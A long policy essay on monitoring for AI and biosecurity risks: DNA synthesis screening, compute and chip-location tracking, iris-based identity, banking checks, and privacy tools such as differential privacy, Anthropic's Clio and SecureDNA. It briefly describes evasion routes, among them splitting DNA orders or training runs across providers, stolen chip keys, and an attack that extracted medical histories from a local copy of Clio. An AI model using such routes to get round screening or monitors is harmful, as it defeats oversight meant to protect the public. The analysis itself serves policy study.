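On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy on DNA and RNA synthesis that takes full effect in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, a Washington non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, summarizes the main requirements. Scientists with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more DNA letters, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Earlier guidance recommended keeping records for three years, or longer if that wasn't too burdensome, according to ASPR's *SynNA Companion Guide*.

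The operators of the screening software will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. Unless the detailed procedures prevent it, the FBI could receive a scientist's name before anyone has asked what the order was for. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA inside a laboratory. New machines will have to block any job that an approved screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use. An outside screener will therefore check work that used to stay inside the laboratory, although cryptography can hide the sequence.

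*Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) describes forms that IBBIS, a Geneva non-profit, designed for DNA suppliers. A new customer gives a name, email address, phone number, shipping address, institution and website. The supplier checks the name against government watchlists and looks up the address on a map.

Customers have to provide much more information if they order a "sequence of concern", which could help someone build a dangerous agent. They may have to join a video call or show government ID. They also describe the intended use and supply evidence such as publications, grants or permits. If their institution has a biosafety officer, that person can sign the form. The supplier's file then shows what a scientist is working on, possibly years before publication.

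Some honest customers have more trouble passing these checks than others. Legitimate researchers in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use personal email addresses, and some respected laboratories have no formal approval process. Other customers share a name with someone on a watchlist. Suppliers told Carter and colleagues that many customers describe their purpose only as "research purposes", which is too vague to be useful.

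Checking people is also expensive. Earlier research put the cost of investigating the customer behind a flagged order at £73, compared with £0.53 for screening the sequence. Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, tested whether AI could check customers more cheaply. They built 41 customer profiles from real researchers and paired each with a simulated order. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right in 90.2% of its judgements, compared with 89.0% for two human experts. It cost $1.18 per customer, including the time of a person who made the final decision, instead of $14.04.

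Each customer went through four such checks. If the errors were independent, about a third of customers would get at least one wrong result (1 − 0.902⁴ ≈ 34%). The real rate may be lower, because the profiles deliberately included staff of sanctioned institutions and other hard cases. The low price could matter more than the errors, because gathering the information without human review cost only $0.23. A supplier could therefore afford a background check on every customer instead of only those with flagged orders.

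The policy leaves several gaps, which scientists describe in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT points out that an attacker could order many fragments shorter than 50 letters from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worries about benchtop machines already in use, which the policy encourages, but doesn't require, manufacturers to replace or buy back. The policy also doesn't cover privately funded buyers.

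Detecting orders split among suppliers would take more surveillance, because no single supplier can see the whole order. In *Closing the implementation gap*, Peresson and Stadler (2026) propose that benchtop machines log and report who uses them, when, from which institution and in what pattern. They add that European data protection law should limit what data the machines collect and how long it is kept. The European Union's proposed Biotech Act would require suppliers to verify a legitimate need and report suspicious transactions. Under Britain's non-binding guidance, suppliers should verify identity for every order and have customers update their details every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*.

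Two bills in Congress would go further than the White House policy. In Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, the head of a DNA company explains that suppliers want a law because a company that skips the checks can take orders away from those that do them. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June supporting compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

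### Rented computing power

Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, which many developers rent from cloud companies. In 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 but hadn't finalised it when President Trump revoked the order a year later.

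Export law now makes some identity checks necessary. According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, companies have needed a licence since November 19, 2026 for certain shipments of chips to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to firms with headquarters in China and some other countries. A data centre operator can also need a licence if it starts serving such a firm with chips it already has, so it has to find out who its large customers are and who owns them. The rules aren't aimed at small customers, such as a student who rents a few chips for a weekend. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would let the government require licences for remote use of the chips as well.

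In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviews proposals for fuller checks, in which cloud companies would record a customer's owners, key staff and stated purpose. They could also count the chip-hours each customer uses (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run) and raise a warning near a legal threshold. Neither step requires reading the customer's code or data. But a customer can split a project among several providers, who would have to pool their customer records to detect it. The pooled records would show which companies were building AI models and how fast, which would interest competitors as well as regulators.

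### Proof that an account belongs to a human

Some identity checks only try to confirm that a user is a person and has no second account. AI makes this harder because it can now write convincing posts and pass many of the older tests for telling people from software. World, a project that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded, uses a device called the Orb to photograph people's irises. Software turns the iris pattern into a numerical code and compares it with the codes of everyone already enrolled. If there is no match, the person gets a digital credential, and in many countries World has also given them cryptocurrency.

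World needs a lasting record because it can't tell whether someone has enrolled before without keeping something from everyone who has. A passport check, by contrast, can end once an officer has looked at the document. World's comparison of people's codes also has to be extremely accurate. If two different people's codes matched once in a billion comparisons, about 1% of honest newcomers would be wrongly rejected with 10 million people enrolled, and about 63% with a billion enrolled. Faces are probably too alike for this, which is one reason to use irises.

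World has tried to make the record less dangerous, which matters because people cannot replace their irises after a leak. By default, the Orb deletes its photographs after sending them to the user's phone, and World splits the codes into pieces held by separate organisations. Websites should learn only that a verified person is using an account.

Regulators have objected mostly to how World obtained the data. In March 2024 Spain's data protection agency ordered World to stop collecting data for up to three months, after complaints that it had scanned minors and that people couldn't withdraw consent. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner told it to stop in May, after it had scanned 8,302 people there. The commissioner found that World could keep images for up to ten years to train its AI models, and considered that excessive. Training AI models is clearly a second use of images that people provided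 to prove they were human.

In December 2024, the Bavarian authority that leads oversight of World in the European Union ordered it to let people delete their data properly and to erase some of the data it held. World appealed, arguing that its new system makes the codes anonymous. In January 2025, Brazil banned payments for scans because money could distort a person's consent, and in May, Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete the biometric data it had collected there. These orders show that existing privacy law can be applied to a new kind of identity check, though often only after people have given their data.

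### What identity checks have achieved in banking

Banks have applied know-your-customer rules for much longer. American banks must verify their customers' identities, monitor their transactions and report suspicious ones to FinCEN, a bureau of the Treasury. They cannot legally tell a customer about a report. FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year.

Few reports lead to visible action. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 institutions that had filed about 640,000 reports the year before. At the median bank, police or prosecutors followed up on about 4%. At that rate, about 184,000 of all 4.6 million reports would lead to a follow-up.

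Estimates of how much crime the rules stop are also low. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, and that governments seized less than 1% of illicit money, probably around 0.2%. Ronald Pol, a researcher in New Zealand, concluded in 2020 that the rules intercepted less than 0.1% of criminal finances and cost more than a hundred times what authorities recovered. These figures exclude crimes that people gave up because they had no way to hide the money, and they depend on guesses about how much criminals earn.

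American officials reply that how often investigators follow up with a bank is a poor measure of how useful its filings are, because investigators can search the database without contacting anyone. The criminal investigation branch of the US tax agency has found a related bank filing on the main suspect in more than 80% of its cases. That suggests the database helps investigators follow money once a case is open, but it doesn't show how many cases the filings started or made possible.

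Banks also protect themselves by refusing customers. In 2018, GAO estimated that 80% of banks along the American border with Mexico had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk. In Britain, closures rose from about 45,000 in 2016–17 to more than 343,000 in 2021–22, although not all were related to crime. Charities that work in war zones and firms that send migrants' wages home have had particular trouble finding a bank.

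Regulators say they never asked banks to reject whole categories of customers, and American agencies have told banks to assess each customer's risk instead. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found in 2023 that the most common reasons for account closures were inactivity and concern about financial crime. Banks reported no closures caused mainly by a customer's political views. Since April 2026, British banks have generally had to give customers with new contracts 90 days' notice of a closure and an explanation. There are exceptions for suspected crime, so the people who most need to contest a suspicion may still be told nothing.

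The banks' behaviour makes sense given the penalties. In 2024 TD Bank agreed to pay American authorities about $3 billion, partly because it had left trillions of dollars in transactions unmonitored. An unnecessary report costs a bank very little by comparison, and closing an account loses it only one customer. A DNA supplier that has to spend £73 investigating a small order has the same reason to turn away an unfamiliar laboratory.

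DNA screening should still produce better reports than bank monitoring does, because a match to a known pathogen is a much more specific warning than an unusual deposit. Stopping an engineered epidemic would also justify far more false alerts than seizing a drug dealer's money would. Checks on AI customers look more like bank monitoring, because whether a request to probe a server is suspicious depends on who owns the server, which the AI company often can't verify.

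### How governments could track compute

Billing records are the simplest source of data on the use of computing power. Cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses, for how long, how the machines are connected and how much power they draw. These records reveal much less about lawful users than a search of their files would, but they still show when a start-up began a large project and how much it spent. They don't cover machines that a company owns and runs itself.

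Software can also infer what the chips are being used for. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use, network traffic and memory activity, when nobody was trying to fool them. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training runs that a regulator wants to know about. If the classifier is right 95% of the time for both kinds of job, it finds 95 of the 100 and wrongly flags 495 others, so about one alert in six is correct. To tell which alerts are correct, someone has to ask the customers what they were doing or look at their code.

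Electricity use reveals even less about individuals, but it is a cruder signal. Training the BLOOM language model used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. A meter or an infrared image can reveal a large computing site, but the site may be used for something other than AI, such as weather forecasting.

Chips could also report where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

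**greatest possible distance = round-trip time × 200 km ÷ 2**

If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip smuggled there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A slow network can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not closer. According to Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the main danger is that someone extracts the chip's key and answers from another place.

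A more ambitious design would have the chip count its own calculations. Nvidia built such counters into its H100 chip for debugging, but they are easy to tamper with. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

Under a treaty, foreign inspectors could visit data centres, count chips and install cameras to make sure the chips stay there. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately if governments allowed it. Inspectors could also rerun part of the declared work on a computer that both sides trust, to check that nobody is secretly training a large model. They could interview staff and encourage whistleblowers too.

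| Method | What it reveals about lawful users | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud usage records | Who pays, and the size and timing of a project | Privately owned machines, work split among providers |
| Workload classification | Probably whether a customer is training a model | Training disguised as other work |
| Power and heat | That a large site is running | What the site is computing |
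| Chip location | The country or region of the chip, and when it is online | Chips with stolen keys, older chips |
| Counters on the chip | How much computing its owner does | Tampering, older chips |
| Treaty inspection | Staff on camera; possibly code and training data | Sites and chips that nobody declared |

Rerunning a customer's work is the most intrusive method, since training data can include medical notes or private messages. Scher and Thiergart prefer limiting how much data can enter or leave a group of, say, 128 chips, which requires no access to code. The chips could still be used to answer users' questions but couldn't be efficiently combined with others for a large training run. Because this makes forbidden training difficult, inspectors have less need to monitor other uses of the chips.

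### The Chip Security Act and China's objections

The United States is close to requiring location checks by law. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require them for advanced AI chips before export, mainly to stop smuggling to China. A House committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Senate then put it in its version of the annual defence bill. On December 3 the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final text, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers must still pass the defence bill, and the president must sign it. In November the administration advised lawmakers on the three chip bills in the package but did not endorse them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense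 bill* (2026).

The effect on privacy depends on how the department carries out the law. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would have accepted timed signals, inspections at the buyer's site, or regular certification by an American company that it still controlled the chips. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, says that timed signals protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. That is broadly right for the signal alone, because it places a chip within a circle hundreds of kilometres wide, which identifies a country more easily than a person. An inspection reveals more. The committee's version also required chip makers to tell the government about credible signs of diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

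China objected long before the bill reached this stage. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a less powerful chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking, as well as claims that Nvidia already had the technology to track chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches, and its security chief wrote that building them in would help hackers. China published no technical evidence of a backdoor.

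A chip can respond to a location request without being able to read its owner's data or switch itself off. But some of the designs Ansari reviews would stop a chip after a set number of calculations unless its owner had a valid licence, and a foreign buyer can't easily tell whether the same secure hardware would later get that function. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built location software that customers could choose to install. Because the software is optional, it avoids some of this suspicion but would do little to catch smugglers.

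Mistrust could also defeat the security purpose. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls that strict American export rules on satellites in 1998 encouraged foreign companies to sell models without American parts. He expects customers to turn to Chinese chips in the same way, and quotes the industry's warning that the tracking mechanisms are "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Timed signals are simpler than this warning suggests, but protecting the secret key from a government that physically holds the chip remains unproven.

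### A few large data centres or many small machines

Supporters of compute monitoring argue that it spares ordinary people from surveillance. In Ansari's summary, they reason that large training runs need a lot of power and equipment, that governments can restrict who gets the chips, and that anyone can count calculations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. An H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, so reaching the threshold takes almost 7 million chip-hours, or 5,000 chips for 58 days. A hobbyist would not reach it by accident, and monitoring the few companies that can reach it would be far less intrusive than scanning hundreds of millions of people's conversations.

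Tracking is difficult because training requires less computing power over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. After five years at that rate, the same result would take about 1/180 as much compute. Many university departments own a server with eight H100s, which could then do the work in about 200 days.

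Developers could also spread a training run over many smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 chips could together break a treaty, so inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres. A draft treaty that Scher and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2025 would monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, about two servers, and restrict research that makes training more efficient. To enforce that restriction, inspectors would need to know what individual scientists were working on.

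Whether monitoring spreads this way depends on the threshold's purpose. If a government wants to watch whoever is building the most powerful models, it can raise the threshold as those models grow. Researchers have already recommended raising the EU's threshold tenfold, which would reduce the number of developers under scrutiny. If a government wants to stop anyone from reaching a particular dangerous capability, it has to lower the threshold every year, and eventually it will be monitoring people with one machine. Compute monitoring can give governments time to prepare for such a capability, but they have to watch more people the longer they use it to prevent anyone from reaching that capability.

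## Technical limits on what a monitor can learn

Much monitoring depends on a ministry or company promising to use the detailed records it collects for only one purpose, as Singapore did with TraceTogether. Engineers can sometimes make this promise unnecessary through data minimisation, which means collecting and keeping only the data that the stated purpose needs, because nobody can misuse a detailed record that was never made.

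In September 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, proposed building public sensors that would provably output very little and delete everything else. A drone detector, for example, might report only that a drone had passed. Any citizen could take a sensor apart to check it.

### How many sensors to open

Citizens could check for secretly altered sensors by opening a random sample rather than every device. If an operator has altered 1% of its sensors, each random check has a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong, and 300 checks have a 0.99³⁰⁰ chance, or about 5%, of all finding nothing. So 300 checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered sensor. The total number of sensors hardly matters, so 300 checks would work almost as well for a country with a million sensors as for a city with 10,000.

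An operator who wants to watch only a few people can alter far fewer than 1%. The table shows what happens in a city with 10,000 sensors.

| Altered sensors | Chance that 300 random checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 300 |
| 20 | 46% | 1,400 |
| 5 | 14% | 4,500 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

Random inspection defends well against mass surveillance but poorly against targeted surveillance. It would probably miss five altered cameras around a newspaper's offices, though they could record every source who came to the door. Citizens could improve their chances of finding such cameras by also checking the places where they most expect abuse.

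Inspectors also have to recognise alterations. They might spot an extra radio or memory card, but probably not a change inside a chip. An operator who can update the software remotely could restore the approved version before an inspection. Opening a sensor also doesn't show what happens to its output afterwards, or what a nearby ordinary camera records.

Deletion is especially hard to verify, because copying a video leaves the original unchanged. A claim that no video was kept is more convincing if the device has nowhere to store video and no connection fast enough to send it.

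### Contacts that stay on the phone

Apple and Google's Covid-19 exposure notification system, which Singapore turned down, kept the record of contacts on people's own phones. Each phone broadcast a random code over Bluetooth and changed it every 10 to 20 minutes, so nobody could use it to follow the phone for long. Nearby phones received these codes and stored them for about two weeks.

If a user tested positive and agreed to warn others, their phone sent a central server the keys it had used to generate its codes. Everyone else's phone downloaded these keys, worked out the codes and checked its memory for matches. The warning didn't name the infected person, although someone who had met only one person that week could guess who it was.

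The best evidence that this worked comes from England and Wales, where about 16.5 million people, or 28% of the population, regularly used an app based on the system. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) estimated in two ways how many cases the app prevented in the last three months of 2020. A model based on the number of warnings and how often the people warned later tested positive gave 284,000 cases (range 108,000 to 450,000). Comparing neighbouring areas with different levels of app use gave 594,000 (range 317,000 to 914,000). With 1.9 million cases recorded in that period, these estimates imply that the app prevented roughly 13% or 24% of the cases that would otherwise have occurred.

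Neither estimate comes from a randomised trial. People in areas with many users may have been more careful in other ways, which would make the higher figure too high. Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023) report in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* that after a new version of the app began sending 2.9 times as many warnings per case in late October 2020, the estimated effect grew by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. One would expect this if the warnings worked, but the model uses the number of warnings to estimate the effect, so its estimate was bound to rise. Kendall and colleagues estimate that the app prevented about a million cases and 9,600 deaths in its first year.

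The app's private design doesn't seem to have made its warnings less accurate. According to Wymant and colleagues, about 6% of the people it warned later tested positive, compared with 6.9% of the close contacts found by human tracers, who had names and phone numbers.

Collecting so little data did make the app harder to evaluate. Kendall and colleagues write that their data was "anonymised, aggregated and minimal", and they had little information on whether people followed the advice to isolate. They could compare areas only because users had entered the first half of their postcode. Operators of a system that collects almost no data may struggle to show that it is worth continuing.

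This design suited exposure notification because the people warned usually had a reason to act. They could take a test or stay at home without any official learning their name. If a phone detects that its owner is planning an attack, the owner won't turn himself in, so a security monitor has to alert someone else.

### Mixing samples and adding noise

The two main protections in biological monitoring are pooling samples and filtering out human DNA, and pooling is much harder to reverse. SecureBio's nasal swab programme uses both. Once 50 swabs are in the same tube, nobody can separate them, even if a later government wants to. The filter is software, so the laboratory can switch it off for the next sample or keep the unfiltered file.

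Statistics can have a stronger guarantee, called differential privacy. The publisher adds random noise, so that the results would be almost equally likely with or without any one person's data. Formally, a procedure *M* has this property, with a privacy parameter ε, if the following holds for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's data, and for any set of possible results *S*:

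**Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S]**

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At zero, the results wouldn't depend on the data at all.

Suppose a city wants to know how many of 10,000 phone owners visited a clinic this week. Each phone flips a virtual coin. On heads, it sends the true answer. On tails, it flips again and sends "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who visited the clinic then has a 75% chance of sending "yes", and someone who didn't has a 25% chance. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

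If nobody had visited the clinic, about 2,500 phones would send "yes" by chance. Every 100 visitors add about 50 to that number. If the city receives 3,000 yeses, it can estimate that about 1,000 people, or 10%, visited, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. But one person's "yes" reveals little. If there was a 1% chance that Maria had visited, a "yes" from her phone raises it only to about 3%.

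The method needs many phones. With 100, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points. Its privacy protection also weakens when questions are repeated. If each phone answered the same question for ten days with new coin flips, the ratio of 3 could grow to 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. A monitor that runs for years therefore has to limit how many questions it asks or accept much more noise.

The US Census Bureau protected people in its 2020 census statistics with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the published results. This works for a census because nobody needs to know about any particular resident. But the same limit prevents differential privacy from finding a lone attacker, because results that clearly showed whether one person in a city was building a weapon would exceed it.

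### Clio and the conversations nobody reads

Conversations are harder than numbers to protect by adding noise. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe Clio, a tool that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without staff reading their conversations. They thought formal guarantees such as differential privacy were difficult to apply to detailed written descriptions, so they combined several imperfect protections.

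A language model first summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out private details. Software then groups similar summaries, such as requests for help with a CV, and discards groups with too few accounts or conversations. A model writes a short description of each remaining group, and analysts see only the descriptions that pass another check for private information.

The team used a language model to check 5,000 conversations for leaks. It found private information in about 10% of the original conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. Information counted as private if it could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation. The model gave the right answer for 98% of 1,237 test examples, so it could have missed an occasional leak.

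That test didn't include anyone trying to cause a leak. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, attacked a local copy of Clio and extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the artificial conversations they targeted.

Anthropic has since given outsiders access to the tool's results. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how three research teams each studied about 250,000 conversations but saw only descriptions and totals for groups of conversations. A team at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the team identified no one but linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to require larger groups.

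Anthropic considers an attack like the one on the local copy possible, but so difficult that the effort is "far out of proportion to the reward". Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit doesn't rule out their attack, and that audits are most informative when they assume a stronger attacker than seems practical today. They have a point, because two weeks of failed attempts are much less reassuring about an intelligence agency than about a curious outsider.

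Privacy also makes mistakes harder to find. The researchers couldn't read the conversations to check whether the model had sorted them correctly. Anthropic withheld all the results for one of the Oxford team's questions because it strongly suspected that bad wording had made them misleading.

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can link the results to individual accounts. This has helped the company find networks of automated accounts producing spam. But Tamkin and colleagues say that even then Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations, so a company looking for one would-be bomber still has to scan conversations individually.

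Tamkin and colleagues estimate that their tool can process 100,000 conversations for about $49. At that rate, a billion would cost under $500,000. A government could easily afford to run a similar system without the privacy protections.

### Matching DNA orders without reading them

Encrypted matching can find individual cases if there is already a list of what to look for. SecureDNA, a free system for DNA suppliers, uses it to screen orders against a list of dangerous sequences. The system tries to do this without revealing either, because a customer's order may be a trade secret and the list could help an attacker.

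The usual way to compare secrets is to turn each one into a code with a formula that is very hard to reverse. That isn't enough here, because the sequences are so short that someone could calculate the codes for huge numbers of them and look for matches. SecureDNA therefore uses a secret key, split among several servers. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, explain the process:

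1. The supplier's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces, some only 30 DNA letters long.
2. It disguises each piece with a random number and sends it to the key servers.
3. The servers apply their shares of the key without being able to see what the piece is.
4. The supplier's software removes the random number, which leaves a code that nobody could have calculated without the key.
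5. A database compares this code with the codes of dangerous sequences and returns "accepted", "alert" or "denied".

The disguise works because the order of the operations doesn't matter. In simplified form, if a piece is the number *x*, the software sends *x*ʳ, where *r* is the random number. The servers raise this to the power of the key, *k*, and the software then undoes *r*, leaving *x*ᵏ. This keeps *k* hidden from the software and *x* hidden from the servers.

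A harmless order reveals to the database its length and possibly whether it has pieces in common with other orders, but not its sequence. A match also reveals which hazard was involved. In one possible set-up, any three of five key servers can do the calculation together, so an intruder would have to break into three of them before the system next changed the key shares.

Baum and colleagues tested the system on 67 million DNA letters from real orders in the United States, Europe and China. It denied 0.41% of the genes, each closely related to a listed hazard. The trial shows that false alarms are rare, but it did not measure how many dangerous orders a skilled attacker could get past the system.

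Good cryptography doesn't guarantee a secure system. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) reports a flaw in how the system's computers verified each other's identity. The flaw weakened the protection of the hazard list, although the analysts didn't break the encryption. A later version fixed the flaw. SecureDNA's developers also told the analysts that the system relies partly on monitoring for unusual behaviour, using code the analysts hadn't seen.

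Encrypted matching mainly hides the order from whoever runs the screening. The supplier still knows what it is making and, if it checks identities, who ordered it. Encrypted matching also offers no protection against an attacker who uses a supplier that doesn't screen. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have publicly identifiable screening.

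### Proofs and sealed chips

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Leila has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and wants to prove to a colour-blind friend that they differ. The friend hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Leila says whether he swapped them. If she were bluffing, she would be right half the time, so her chance of getting through 20 rounds would be about one in a million. Her friend ends up convinced, but still doesn't know which ball is red.

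World, the project that scans people's irises, lets a user's phone prove mathematically to a website that it holds one of the credentials World has issued, without revealing which one. But the proof can't show that the person holding the phone is the person who was scanned. Similarly, a camera could prove that it had run an approved program on an image, but it couldn't prove that nobody had kept a copy.

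Secure hardware can help with this second problem. Some processors have a sealed area that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read, and can sign a statement about which program is running there. The messaging app Signal uses such processors to find out which of a user's contacts are also on Signal without letting its staff see the address book.

These seals sometimes fail. In 2018, researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract the signing keys from Intel processors. With such a key, a dishonest operator could falsely certify that a server was running the approved program. Intel released fixes, but users had been relying on a guarantee they could not check themselves.

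Ansari argues that hardware for monitoring AI chips should be designed to be tamper-evident instead of tamper-proof, as in international nuclear inspections. Tampering should leave traces even if a determined state can't be kept out. That would also make Buterin's inspections more useful, because an ordinary citizen is much more likely to notice a broken seal than an altered chip.

### What a private design leaves open

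Many of these protections are settings that the operator can change. Anthropic can lower Clio's minimum group size, and a phone maker can send out an update that uploads contacts. A legal order can also compel a company to redesign its product. Physical limits are harder to remove. A government that wants sound from a sensor without a microphone has to send someone to install one, and people may notice.

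Encryption also doesn't make a detector more accurate. The system in the earlier example would flag the same 8 million innocent people if it ran entirely on encrypted data. Everyone else would have more privacy, but someone would still have to look at the people it flagged, because a monitor meant to stop an attacker must eventually identify a suspect.

A small output can also reveal a lot. In principle, 33 well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one person among 8 billion. A camera that reports only whether someone on a watchlist has just passed reveals very little each time, but a thousand such cameras could track a dissident across a city. Even a sensor that identifies nobody can be used for repression, because an alert that more than 50 people have gathered in a square is enough for police to break up protests there.

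Such abuse is harder to detect when what a system looks for is kept secret. In 2021 Apple announced a plan to compare photos on iPhones with an encrypted list of known child abuse images before they were uploaded to its cloud storage. Critics warned that governments could press the company to add other images, such as political ones, and that users would be unable to tell. Apple said it would refuse such demands, but abandoned the plan in 2022.

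SecureDNA's list is also secret, and Baum and colleagues designed the system so that scientists could add new threats without revealing them to the organisations running it. An improper addition would probably do little harm beyond delaying a legitimate experiment, but in a system that scanned messages, the same secrecy could hide a list of banned political opinions.

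## Legal limits and independent oversight

The law has to govern the choices that a monitoring system's design leaves to its operators. For example, police may need a judge's permission to search a camera network for a face, and may have to delete footage after a month. Such rules cost far less than redesigning the cameras, but they work only if officials obey them or someone outside the police can detect violations.

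### Necessity and proportionality

In Europe, a government that monitors people generally has to show that a clear law allows it, that the aim is legitimate, that no less intrusive method would work, and that the benefit justifies the intrusion. Suppose a city wants face-recognition cameras around a stadium to guard against drones. The aim is legitimate, but radar can find a drone without recording anyone's face, so the cameras would probably not count as necessary.

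The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has applied these tests to telephone and internet metadata. A 2006 directive made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's calls, emails and locations for between six months and two years. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) the Court struck the directive down, partly because it covered people with no connection to crime. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016) it ruled that national laws couldn't require companies to keep such records for everyone either.

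Governments kept asking for exceptions, and the Court has granted several. Since *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a country facing a serious threat to national security may make companies keep everyone's records for a limited period, which it can extend while the threat lasts. In 2024 the Court also allowed an exception unrelated to national security, letting France use stored internet addresses to identify people who share copyrighted files, provided that officials can't use the addresses to build a detailed picture of someone's private life.

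In 2021 France began using the national security exception through one-year decrees, which it has renewed repeatedly. Judges can review such a decree but seldom have the information to contradict a government that says a threat is still serious. A government could cite AI-assisted attacks to renew a decree every year for decades.

The European Court of Human Rights has been more lenient about bulk collection. In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021), which campaigners brought after the Snowden leaks, the court held that a state may intercept messages in bulk if it has safeguards at every stage, from the first interception to an analyst reading someone's email. Britain's system failed because a minister, rather than an independent body, had authorised the interception. The warrant applications also didn't describe the kinds of search terms analysts would use, and analysts could search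 for a named person without prior internal approval. The judgment came eight years after the leaks, and Parliament had already replaced the law by then.

### Purpose limitation and deletion

EU data protection law includes purpose limitation, which bars the use of data gathered for one purpose for an incompatible one, though national laws can make exceptions. During the pandemic, Germany went further and barred police from using Covid contact data at all. But in late 2021, police in Mainz investigating a man's fatal fall got the details of 21 restaurant guests from the Luca check-in app through the local health office. Prosecutors later admitted that there had been no legal basis for this and apologised. The German rule didn't prevent the misuse, but it made clear that the police were in the wrong. In Singapore, by contrast, the law had always allowed police to access data from the contact-tracing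 app TraceTogether.

Retention limits protect people even from officials who would ignore rules on how data may be used, because nobody can search data that no longer exists. In *S and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain couldn't keep the DNA profiles and fingerprints of unconvicted people indefinitely. Parliament changed the law in 2012, and the government removed more than 1.7 million DNA profiles from the national database. Deletion was fairly easy to check because the profiles were all in that database.

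In 2023 a tribunal found that MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, had unlawfully kept some intercepted data for years. Data had spread to systems without proper deletion controls, and judges had kept approving the agency's warrants based on incorrect assurances.

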